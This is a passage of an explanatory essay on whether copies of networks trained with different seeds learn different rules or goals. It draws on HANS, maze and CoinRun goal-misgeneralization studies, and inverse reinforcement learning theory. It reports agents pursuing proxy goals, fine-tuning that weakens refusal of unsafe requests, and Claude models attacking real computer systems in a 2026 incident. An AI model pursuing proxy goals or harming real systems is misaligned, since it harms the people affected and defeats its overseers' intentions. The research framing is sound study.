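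Real scores may not follow normal curves, though. A better measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen valid pair gets a higher entailment score than a randomly chosen invalid one. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a copy with 0% accuracy on the swaps and a high AUC would have the relevant information but a badly placed threshold.

### Same or different?

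Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) used AUC this way in vision. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, they trained image models to judge whether two objects in a picture are the same. Their best model was a transformer trained first on captioned images and then on pairs of squiggles. They trained it with five seeds, which changed only how the training pictures were grouped into batches. Most of the copies scored nearly 100% on handwritten characters, colored shapes and photographs of objects, but one did much worse on all three. Two of the five copies of a convolutional network trained on handwritten characters did much worse.

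The weak copies may have learned what "same" means despite their low accuracy. Other results from the same experiments show that accuracy can understate what a model can do. When the transformer learned from colored shapes instead of squiggles, its median accuracy on handwritten characters was 55.4%, barely better than guessing. But its median AUC was 0.91, so it could usually tell the two kinds of picture apart and its threshold was badly placed. On squiggles its accuracy was 50.0% and its AUC only 0.62, which suggests a real lack of ability. Tartaglini and colleagues report medians over the five seeds, so we can't tell from these figures which problem the weak copies had.

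They also tested for specific rules by setting one cue against another. A transformer with no pretraining, trained on colored shapes, classified two objects as the same 86% of the time when only their color matched, and 15% of the time when only their shape matched. A model that simply lacked skill would not make such regular errors, which show that this one was comparing colors.

### Copies that split into two groups

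*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of language models learning different rules from different seeds. The paper expands the study in which copies trained to add numbers fell into two clusters. In a new experiment, the team trained small language models to turn statements into questions. English speakers do this by moving the main auxiliary verb to the front, but in every training example, moving the first auxiliary verb gave the same answer.

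The two rules gave different answers on the test sentences. The correct rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the simpler rule turns it into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" In one setting, with 80 seeds, most of the six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule. The three-layer models clustered around 70%. The team attributes this to a lack of capacity to learn either rule properly, so these models were limited in skill even though they scored well above 0%.

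In the addition experiment, the disagreement between models is closer to a difference in capability. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. Exact-match scoring, which counts a sum as wrong if any digit is wrong, might have exaggerated the gap between the two clusters of models. So Zhao and colleagues also measured, on a continuous scale, how badly each model did on the worst digit of each sum, and the two clusters remained.

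Some failures come from the design of the network. In a related task, counting upward from one number to another, one-layer models handled sequences of the trained lengths almost perfectly, but all of them failed on sequences twice as long, regardless of width. Among models with more layers, some seeds succeeded and others failed at the same size. Those networks could have represented a general method, but the failing models did not learn it.

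The failing copies can both lack a skill and follow a heuristic. A method that only works for familiar lengths is a heuristic, and a copy that has no other method can't do longer sums. Following a heuristic differs from lacking a skill only if the copy has a better method available and doesn't use it, which is why it matters so much whether BERT has knowledge it doesn't use.

### Larger and newer models

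Seed studies of larger models are scarce because even fine-tuning them is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out. Zhao and colleagues reduced the cost by randomizing the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model, and then training it further on mixtures of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture.

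When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, copies of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one scoring close to 0% and the other 25% or more. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near zero indicates that a copy failed to answer in the required format, and is little evidence of what the copy had learned. The split disappeared at 1.5 billion parameters, where every copy trained on the same mixture did about as well as guessing or better. In the question experiment, by contrast, the split appeared only in the larger models.

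Recent work on HANS also finds that better models still rely on word overlap. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, using three seeds for each. Average accuracy on HANS overall was about 52% for BERT and 74% for RoBERTa. They then had a language model edit sentence pairs to remove a surface pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. If this lowered the probability a classifier gave to the label associated with the pattern, the classifier had probably been using the pattern. By this test, both models used all three of the overlap patterns studied, with every seed. The edits can also change other features of a sentence, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a model can use overlap as one cue among several without always following the overlap rule. Intermediate scores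 on HANS may reflect differences in how heavily the copies weigh that cue.

Other seed studies measure differences in skill. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), the variance in accuracy across five fine-tuning seeds reached 18.2 on one language task, a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points. Because this accuracy was measured on the task's standard test, the variation shows that some copies learned the task less well, not that equally good copies learned different solutions.

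### Classifiers and goals

None of these differences is a difference in goals in the working sense. A classifier's label doesn't affect which sentences come next, so the classifier has no outcome to steer toward and no obstacle to get around. It would score zero for every goal on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. Saying that a copy of BERT has the goal of answering "entailment" when the words overlap would only restate its rule, as with the Wall copy and its right turns.

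The experiments support the weaker claim that training data does not always determine which rule a model learns. In the question experiment, some copies learned one rule and some learned another from the same data, and both groups applied their rule consistently. Training data might also fail to determine the goals of a system that has them. These tasks can't show whether it does, because a system with goals would also have to predict and evaluate outcomes, and the tasks don't require that.

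Refusing harmful requests is closer to what worries people about an AI system's goals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured how readily language models complied with unsafe requests after fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, with five seeds per model. The harmfulness score of one Llama model with about a billion parameters ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. This looks more like a difference in willingness than in skill, since a model doesn't need to be more capable to comply more often. But slightly different thresholds for refusing would explain the spread just as well as different goals would. Telling those apart requires a task in which the system's choices change what happens next, so that researchers can block one route to an outcome and see whether the system finds another.

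## Do game-playing agents trained with different seeds seek different things?

A network that plays a video game can steer toward an outcome, unlike a sentence classifier. Such networks, called agents, are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries moves and training makes the moves that led to reward more likely. Researchers can then change the game and see where the agent goes.

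### Past the coin

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, but usually ignored the coin.

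Two other games gave similar results. Agents that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In Keys and Chests, an agent gets reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

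Each pattern was consistent across several seeds, so these experiments are poor evidence that the seed determines an agent's goal. In CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward throughout training, yet agents trained with different seeds learned to head for the end of the level. Something else in the training procedure must have made that goal more likely. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a substitute goal, or proxy, may be simpler to learn than the intended one or may bring more frequent feedback. This matters for counting arguments, because two goals can fit the training data equally well without being equally likely to result.

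When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test.

### Through the wall

"Reach the end of the level" could mean heading for the wall or just moving right. To find out which the agent was doing, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent that sought the wall should stop there or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

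The test rules out the wall as the agent's destination, but it doesn't show that the agent has one. The agent may be seeking an outcome, such as being as far right as possible, or it may be following a heuristic, such as "press right, and jump when something is in the way", which would take it through the wall just as reliably. A level where the only way right begins with a long detour to the left would help distinguish the two. The cheese maze gives better evidence of a goal, because an agent that only ever moved up and right would soon get stuck in a dead end.

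The permeable wall also revealed a mismatch between two outputs of the agent's network. PPO, the training method, trains the network to produce a policy, which chooses the moves, and a value estimate, which predicts how much reward is still to come. Training uses the value estimate to judge whether a move turned out better than expected. The value estimate was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference to it. Yet the policy moved the agent straight past that spot.

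The agent's value estimate suggests that it sought the wall, while its behavior suggests that it sought to go right. The value estimate and the policy came from a single training run and share most of one network, so such a disagreement can arise without a change of seed. Agents trained with different seeds could also behave the same way but have different value estimates, or the reverse.

### A hundred copies in a small maze

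In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. It seemed to have learned the target's color rather than its shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with this test. The game shrinks each picture from 512 pixels a side to 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. So in many trials, the agent may have gone to the gem because it was the only object in view.

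They built a simpler version with five-by-five mazes that had no dead ends, and with objects that were always visible and had pure colors. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents. In the first experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, and tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels.

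They measured each agent's capability and preference separately. Capability was the average number of steps the agent took to reach either object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and about 96 for one that moved at random. They needed the capability measure because an agent that wanders aimlessly will also reach one object before the other, and its "choice" is then little evidence of what it was heading for.

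The measure of preference was how often the agent reached a given object first. Even an agent that seeks only one object will sometimes step on the other by accident. To find out how often, the researchers tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object, and it stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time. Choosing an object 80% of the time therefore counts as a full preference for it. If an agent heads for object A in a share p of the levels and for B in the rest, and accidents are equally common both ways, it will reach A first with probability

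0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

so a score of 65% means that the agent was heading for A about three quarters of the time. With 1,000 levels, the standard error of such a score is at most 1.6 points, so large differences between agents are not due to luck in the test.

Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem and remained capable, as in the original experiment. Several had no preference but were just as capable. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most agents in both groups reached their object efficiently. Some seeds seem to have produced agents that seek lines, and others agents that seek yellow things.

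### Which colors an agent relies on

A digital picture consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line on a black background shows up equally well in the red and green channels. An agent can find the line using either channel, and nothing in training favors one over the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that the seed decides which channel an agent comes to rely on. The table shows what this would mean in three of the tests for an agent that used only one channel.

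| Objects in the test | Visible in the red channel | Visible in the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Both | Only the gem |
| Green line and yellow gem | Only the gem | Both |
| Red line and green line | Only the red line | Only the green line |

An agent that uses the green channel goes to the gem when offered a red line and a yellow gem, as if it cared about color. When offered a green line and a yellow gem, it can detect both, and it goes to the line if it has also learned something about shape. The same agent looks like it seeks yellow things in the first test and lines in the second, although neither its target nor its way of finding it has changed.

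The original backgrounds had colored textures that were unevenly spread across the channels, which might explain why the red and green lines had given such different results. To test this, the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the two results became much more alike. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, about as many preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

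If the explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They tended to, though less consistently than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). One agent, for example, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem. It may have learned to go mainly by shape, with a weaker preference for green.

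The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. Only the red channel was useful, so they expected no variation of this kind, but when they offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents again split about evenly. They leave this result unexplained. One clue is that some of these agents chose a red line over a green or blue one more than 80% of the time. An agent indifferent to the other line would choose red less often, so these agents may have been avoiding the other line. The researchers suggest that the agents took it for a wall. A yellow line contains green, so agents that treated green as an obstacle might avoid yellow lines too. In that case, agents from different seeds would differ in how they respond to a color that never marked the target in training.

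Some of the differences between seeds were in skill. When choosing between red and green lines, the agents that preferred red lost some capability, unlike those that preferred green. Some agents also lost capability when one of the objects was a blue line.

The seed in these experiments set the initial weights and also selected the training levels, so we can't tell from the results which of the two mattered. In the first experiment, some agents may have trained, by chance, on more levels whose textures hid the line in one channel. The black backgrounds removed that possibility, and the agents still differed. The remaining differences could come from the initial weights, the maze layouts, or both.

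### One agent in 512

A small group of seeds can miss rare results, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three color channels. They then gave each agent 11 different choices between two objects.

Only one agent, called Agent-439 after its seed, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Reliance on the blue channel might also explain this preference, because an agent that relied on blue would detect the white gem and miss the yellow line. But two other agents very strongly preferred blue lines, and neither combined a strong preference for the gem with high capability.

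Among the other outliers, two agents treated white and yellow lines alike, as if they ignored blue. One had no color preference in any test and was highly capable in all of them. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but this is a capability failure, so it isn't evidence about the agent's goal.

These cases show that rare behavior can appear when only the seed changes, but they don't establish precisely how rare it is. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90 (the exact 95% interval). The outliers also came from a search through more than 5,000 combinations of agent and test, and in a search that large, something was likely to look odd. This makes agent-439's preference seem more special than it is, but the preference is still real, since it held up over 1,000 levels.

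### Different goals or different cues?

The split between the agents could mean that the seeds produced different goals, so that some agents seek lines and others seek yellow things. The agents do have different goals if we define goals by behavior, because capable agents took short routes to different objects in mazes they had never seen.

There is also evidence that such choices can be orderly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach a colored shape in a maze, or first one shape and then another. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. For each agent they gave every object a score s, and predicted that the agent would choose A over B with probability

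1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents' choices therefore came close to a consistent ranking. Agents that valued some outcomes more than others would be expected to produce such a ranking, but so would a much simpler system that approaches whichever object it responds to most strongly. That system's choices would fit a set of scores equally well, and the scores would measure how noticeable each object was.

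Brown and Young used one seed for each sequence of training goals, so they couldn't compare seeds directly. However, they built a model that predicted an agent's choices from its training history alone. It worked well even for histories unlike those they had fitted it to, which suggests that the seed was not the main influence on what their agents chose. Shape also affected these agents' choices more than color did, the opposite of what the original yellow-line experiment seemed to show. Which feature matters more may depend on details such as the network's design and how the objects look at low resolution.

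The agents may instead share one goal and differ in how they detect its object. All of them might be trying to reach the thing that ended the maze in training, with some recognizing it by its red component and some by its green. An agent that uses the green channel would then walk past a red line because it barely registers the line, not because it has rejected it. Similarly, the house-sitter Ben wanted the plants to thrive but wrongly believed that the rain had watered them. This account fits the results on black backgrounds better than a difference between liking lines and liking yellow does, because it explains why one agent can appear to like both.

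The agents may instead have only perceptual heuristics, such as "move toward whatever is bright in the green channel". A maze of 25 squares with no dead ends requires little navigation, and a fixed response to each picture might be enough to cross it in four steps. When both objects were invisible, some of the agents trained on black backgrounds needed only 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for a random agent, so part of their skill was a habit of searching that didn't depend on detecting a target. In Keys and Chests, the game displays the keys an agent has already collected in a corner of the screen, and the agent would occasionally spend the rest of the level trying to reach those pictures. This suggests that it approached anything that looked like a key, since an agent that wanted to have keys would have no reason to pursue pictures of the ones it had already collected.

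It is hard to tell a shared goal from a set of heuristics in agents this simple. To have the shared goal, an agent would need to represent "the thing that ends the maze" separately from the cue it uses to find it. It could then look for another cue when the first one failed. Nothing in training favored such a representation, because the cue and the target always appeared together. The agents also have no memory from one step to the next, so they couldn't discover during a test that a cue was wrong. The heuristic explanation assumes the least and accounts for nearly everything they did. If it is right, the seed changed which cue the agents approached, and saying they had different goals only describes where they ended up by following those cues.

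Whether the agents fail because of a wrong goal or a wrong cue can still matter in practice. Someone relying on them to fetch lines would get the same result either way, but the remedy would differ. The distinction also matters to any argument that treats the agents as evidence about what more capable systems will want.

### When training tells the targets apart

All of these disagreements arose because the training levels did not distinguish between two possible targets. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a small share of the levels does distinguish between them.

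Suppose that the most an agent can score on any level is 1 and the least is 0, and that the cheese is in the corner in all but a share α of the levels. A policy that always goes to the corner does as well as possible on the ordinary levels and loses at most 1 point on each of the others. Its average score V therefore satisfies

V(corner policy) ≥ V(best policy) − α

Training never reaches a perfect score. If it stops within some distance ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, the corner policy scores well enough to be the result. The inequality shows that this can happen, but not how often.

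They studied a remedy that selects levels by regret, the gap between an agent's score on a level and the best score anyone could get there. While the agent trains, a second process looks for levels where its regret is high. An agent that always goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so it gets more of those levels. The team proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible also scores within ε of the best possible average on any new mixture of the levels.

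In the cheese maze, ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. Every regret-based method tested succeeded when 1% of the levels did. The methods were less reliable in Keys and Chests, where one of them did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained eight agents with different seeds for each setting of the cheese maze, but they report the average score and its standard error, not what each agent did, which matters most for comparing goals. An average halfway between success and failure could mean that half of the seeds always go to the cheese, or that every seed goes to it half the time. They do map the behavior of one seed per setting. Some of these agents reached the cheese in most positions but failed in others, so a single agent can fall somewhere between "go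 to the cheese" and "go to the corner".

They also found an effect similar to that of the color channels in another maze, where the cheese usually sat on a dish. The agent's input encoded the cheese's position in one channel and the dish's position in six. Ordinary training often produced agents that went to the dish when the two were apart. Agents were much less likely to do this when the dish had only one channel. The reward was the same in both cases, but the relative prominence of the two objects in the input differed.

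Seeds might also disagree because some agents have progressed further in training. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) followed agents through training in a simplified cheese maze with no inner walls, using 25 seeds. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the levels and anywhere in the rest. In the run they illustrate, the agent at first moved up or left at random. Later it headed for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if that required no detour, and finally it went straight to the cheese. Each change was fairly sudden.

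Their theory describes an idealized learner that weighs the regret of a policy against its complexity. A simple policy with higher regret wins at first, and a more complex one with lower regret takes over after about n* rounds of experience, where

n* / ln n* = Δλ / ΔG

Here Δλ is the difference in complexity and ΔG is the difference in average regret. If the cheese is away from the corner half as often, ΔG is roughly halved and n* slightly more than doubles, so a learner takes longer to stop seeking the corner when evidence against that goal is rare. The link between this idealized learner and real training is still a conjecture, although the sudden changes and rising complexity that Elliott and colleagues observed fit its predictions. If it holds, agents trained with two different seeds could behave differently in a test because training stopped after one had switched but before the other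 had. A researcher could check this by training both for longer and testing them again.

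## How much can behavior alone reveal about a goal?

Several accounts fit the behavior of the agents that chose between colored lines and gems. Inverse reinforcement learning is the formal study of this kind of problem. It tries to infer the reward function behind observed behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward function and searches for behavior that earns a lot of reward.

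### Many rewards for one behavior

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) works out which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. There are usually a great many, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy.

Suppose that an agent lives on a row of three squares, and from any square it walks to the right-hand end and stays there. At least two reward functions fit this behavior. The more obvious one gives the agent 1 for each step it spends on the right-hand square and nothing elsewhere. The other also gives it 0.8 for each step on the left-hand square. Suppose that each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%. Under the second reward function, an agent on the left-hand square would get 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8 by staying there and 0.8 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.9 by walking to the right-hand end, so it would still walk right. Its behavior therefore doesn't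 show whether it cares nothing for the left-hand square or likes it almost as much as the right-hand one.

The general condition is that a policy π is optimal for the reward function R if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here P_a is the matrix of probabilities that action a leads from each state to each other state, P_π is the same matrix for the actions the policy chooses, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount for delay (0.9 in the example). The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state. The condition therefore requires that the agent could never do better by changing a single action. A reward function that gives the same amount everywhere always satisfies it, because every behavior is then equally good.

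Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two sources of this ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability arises because some reward functions lead to the same choices in every possible environment. Adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes only the scale, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. We can ignore such differences without losing any information about the agent's preferences. The constant reward function is also a case of representational unidentifiability, since no experiment can rule it out.

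Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions imply different preferences but the agent's behavior in the environment doesn't reveal the difference. Observing the agent in new environments can remove this ambiguity. For example, if we put a wall in front of the right-hand square, an agent that values the left-hand square will go there, and one that doesn't will have no reason to.

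Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with complete control over the effects of actions could recover the reward function, up to scale, in a small number of experiments. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states. Then, for every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, the agent is indifferent when the state is worth 1 − α. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so ten rounds narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

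Real experimenters have less control, but varying the environment still helps. Amin and Singh simulated 10-by-10 grids in which one square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. When they inferred the rewards from a single maze, their estimate for at least one square was off by more than 5 points, even with the best combination of maze and method.

This seems encouraging for seed studies, since researchers can test copies of a network in as many mazes as they like. However, the proof assumes that the agent acts optimally in every new environment, which requires information about how that environment works. A network may lack that information in an unfamiliar maze.

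### Goals and planning flaws

Inferring a goal from behavior is much harder without the assumption that the agent behaves optimally. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) explains the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

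For any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that produces π from that reward. The proof takes one line, since one can choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. This result was developed mainly with people in mind, but it applies to any agent. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because the result holds even for an observer who knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation.

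One would expect simplicity to exclude such contrived explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and show that three contrived explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The agent has no preferences, and its planner always produces π.
- The agent gets a reward for doing whatever π prescribes, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
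- The agent gets a penalty for doing whatever π prescribes, and its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The simplest explanation consists of a planner and a reward function. Running the planner on the reward function yields π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three explanations. In a reasonable programming language, the programs for these three are therefore at most a small constant longer than the program for the simplest one.

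Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its reverse. If planner p with reward R explains the behavior, so does a planner that does the opposite of p with reward −R. The house-sitter Ada may water the plants because she wants them to thrive and knows how to look after them, or because she wants them dead and reliably chooses the worst way to kill them. The two explanations are about equally simple, because adding two minus signs to a program for one gives a program for the other.

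These explanations predict the same behavior from Ada in every situation, so the choice between them doesn't matter unless her planning changes. If she became better at getting what she wants, the plants would flourish according to one explanation and die according to the other. Similarly, someone who expects a more capable version of an AI system to pursue the same goal needs to know which part of its current behavior reflects that goal.

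Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanations we'd consider reasonable are more complex than the contrived ones, because the reasonable ones have to specify many particular human biases. They present this as a conjecture, and it might not hold for a small network with few quirks. The result about reversed rewards doesn't depend on this conjecture.

People constantly judge each other's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior, and that people can't get these assumptions from observation alone. The behavioral measures of goals also rely on such assumptions. For example, MacDermott and colleagues' score treats a system's mistakes as random noise around the best choice, so a system with a consistent bias could appear to have a different goal from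 the one it has.

The result means that whatever two copies trained with different seeds do, their behavior can be explained by a single reward function that both pursue, each with its own planner. Disagreement alone therefore never shows that their goals differ. Researchers could assume that the copies plan equally well, since they have the same design and training, but they would need to check this, because the language models learned to add long numbers with some seeds and not with others.

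### The same goal with different beliefs

Two copies that plan perfectly toward the same goal may also disagree because their world models differ. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Its known goal is to maximize the share of patients who recover. It has learned exactly how often each treatment works for patients with healthy blood pressure and for those without. A hospital now wants to use it for patients who take a second drug, which gives all of them healthy blood pressure.

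Patients come in five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart directly. The table shows two world models that the AI might have. The first answer in each cell is whether the patient recovers with treatment 0, and the second is whether they recover with treatment 1.

| Patient type | Blood pressure without the second drug | Outcomes in training, both models | Outcomes with the second drug, model A | Outcomes with the second drug, model B |
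|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy | No / yes | No / yes | No / yes |
| 2 | Unhealthy | No / yes | No / no | Yes / no |
| 3 | Unhealthy | Yes / no | No / yes | Yes / no |
| 4 | Healthy | Yes / yes | Yes / yes | Yes / yes |
| 5 | Unhealthy | No / no | No / yes | Yes / no |
| Share who recover | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

The models fit the training data equally well, and both favor treatment 1 there. For patients on the second drug, model A still favors treatment 1, but model B favors treatment 0.

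We can also work out how far the AI's preference could go in either direction. The 40% of patients who already had healthy blood pressure will respond as before. Treatment 1 cures all of them, which is 0.4 of the whole group, and treatment 0 cures half of them, or 0.2. The training data contain no information about how the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure were healthy, so the AI could expect a treatment to cure all of them or none. It could therefore expect a recovery rate between 0.4 and 1.0 for treatment 1, and between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0. Its preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is the difference between the two rates:

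lowest: 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

highest: 1.0 − 0.2 = +0.8

Since the range includes both negative and positive numbers, an observer can't rule out either choice.

Suppose that one seed produced an AI with model A and another produced an AI with model B. The two have the same goal, are equally skilled, and made the same choices throughout training, yet they give the new patients opposite treatments. Someone who saw only the disagreement might conclude that one of them no longer cared about recovery. The question of whether behavior reflects a system's goals or its beliefs also arises with current AIs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) retracted the company's explanation that its Claude models had attacked real computer systems because they believed the systems were simulated. One reason for the retraction was that a model carried on when researchers strengthened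 the evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

Better coverage in training narrows the range. The range's width is twice the share of patients whose response is unknown, so if 90% of the patients had had healthy blood pressure, the width would have been 0.2 instead of 1.2. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing an AI in several environments can narrow the range further. But if the AI learns that something about the patients' blood pressure has changed without learning what, its preference can lie anywhere from −1 to +1, and we can't infer anything about its choice from its past behavior.

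The range also widens if the goal is uncertain. Suppose the AI has its own standard of recovery, and at least 90% of the patients who recover by the intended standard also meet the AI's standard. The limits then become −0.64 and +0.82. If we don't know how the two standards are related, the limits are −1 and +1 again.

Friedl and colleagues define an environment as ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are best for both under every condition used in training. The cheese room is ambiguous between reaching the cheese and reaching the corner. They prove that if training could produce any of the agents that perform optimally in such an environment, it could produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. Real training may favor some of these agents over others, as the CoinRun agents' consistent preference for the end of the level suggests.

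### Does a system use the skills it has?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate a lack of skill from a failure to use it by measuring a model's skills one at a time, calculating how well it could do if it used them fully, and comparing this with what it does. Their score is

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its skills − random performance)

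A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its skills, even if those skills are poor, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from a set of three to five. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimeters high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%, so it should measure each block several times. To find out how well the model can estimate heights, Everitt and colleagues separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors.

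They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times. In each simulation they took the true heights of a set of blocks, added to each height a randomly chosen error from the model's record, and picked the two blocks that appeared tallest. The average true height of these pairs is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully in the larger task as in the smaller one. Picking two blocks at random gives the baseline.

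For example, with three blocks, a random pair has an average height of 15 centimeters, and the best pair averages 16.25. If a model's measuring skill would allow it to reach 16 centimeters, but its towers average 15.5, its score is (15.5 − 15) / (16 − 15) = 0.5. (The figures of 16 and 15.5 are invented.)

Other tasks required the model to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Separate tests covered thinking of possible arrangements, calculating their heights, choosing the best one and building it. To make building harder, the researchers replaced some of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia.

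Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, all now well behind the best systems. Most did not make full use of their skills, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then started building without doing so. Two of OpenAI's models were almost perfect at building a given arrangement, but did no better than the others when they also had to work out which arrangement to build.

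The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still did much worse than its skills allowed.

A similar test could help interpret disagreement between seeds. A copy that performs badly lacks a skill if it scores near 1, but if it scores near 0, it has the skills and doesn't apply them to the goal. As a related precaution, Arghal and colleagues tested their model's basic capabilities before assessing its pursuit of the goal. Everitt and colleagues ran each model with 30 seeds per task, but these were repeated runs of the same trained model, not separately trained copies.

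The method assumes that the model understands how the smaller tasks combine. Otherwise, a failure of planning will look like a lack of effort. It also assumes that the model tries harder, relative to its ability, on the small tasks than on the large one. The score covers only the goal stated in the prompt. A model that measures too little might have another goal, or might just have learned from its training to keep its answers short. The separate skills of a game-playing agent are also hard to test because it can't follow instructions, but retraining it on a few examples, as with BERT, might work instead.

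### Weighing the explanations

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much each kind of evidence can contribute. Suppose two copies of a network behave differently in a new environment, and there are three possible explanations: they have different goals, follow different heuristics, or differ in capability. We start by treating these as equally likely. We then multiply the probability of each explanation by its likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

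The first piece of evidence is that the two copies disagree. The second is that both are competent on the new task, meaning each efficiently reaches some outcome. All the numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Likelihood of disagreement | Probability after disagreement | Likelihood of competence | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different goals | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
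| Different heuristics | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
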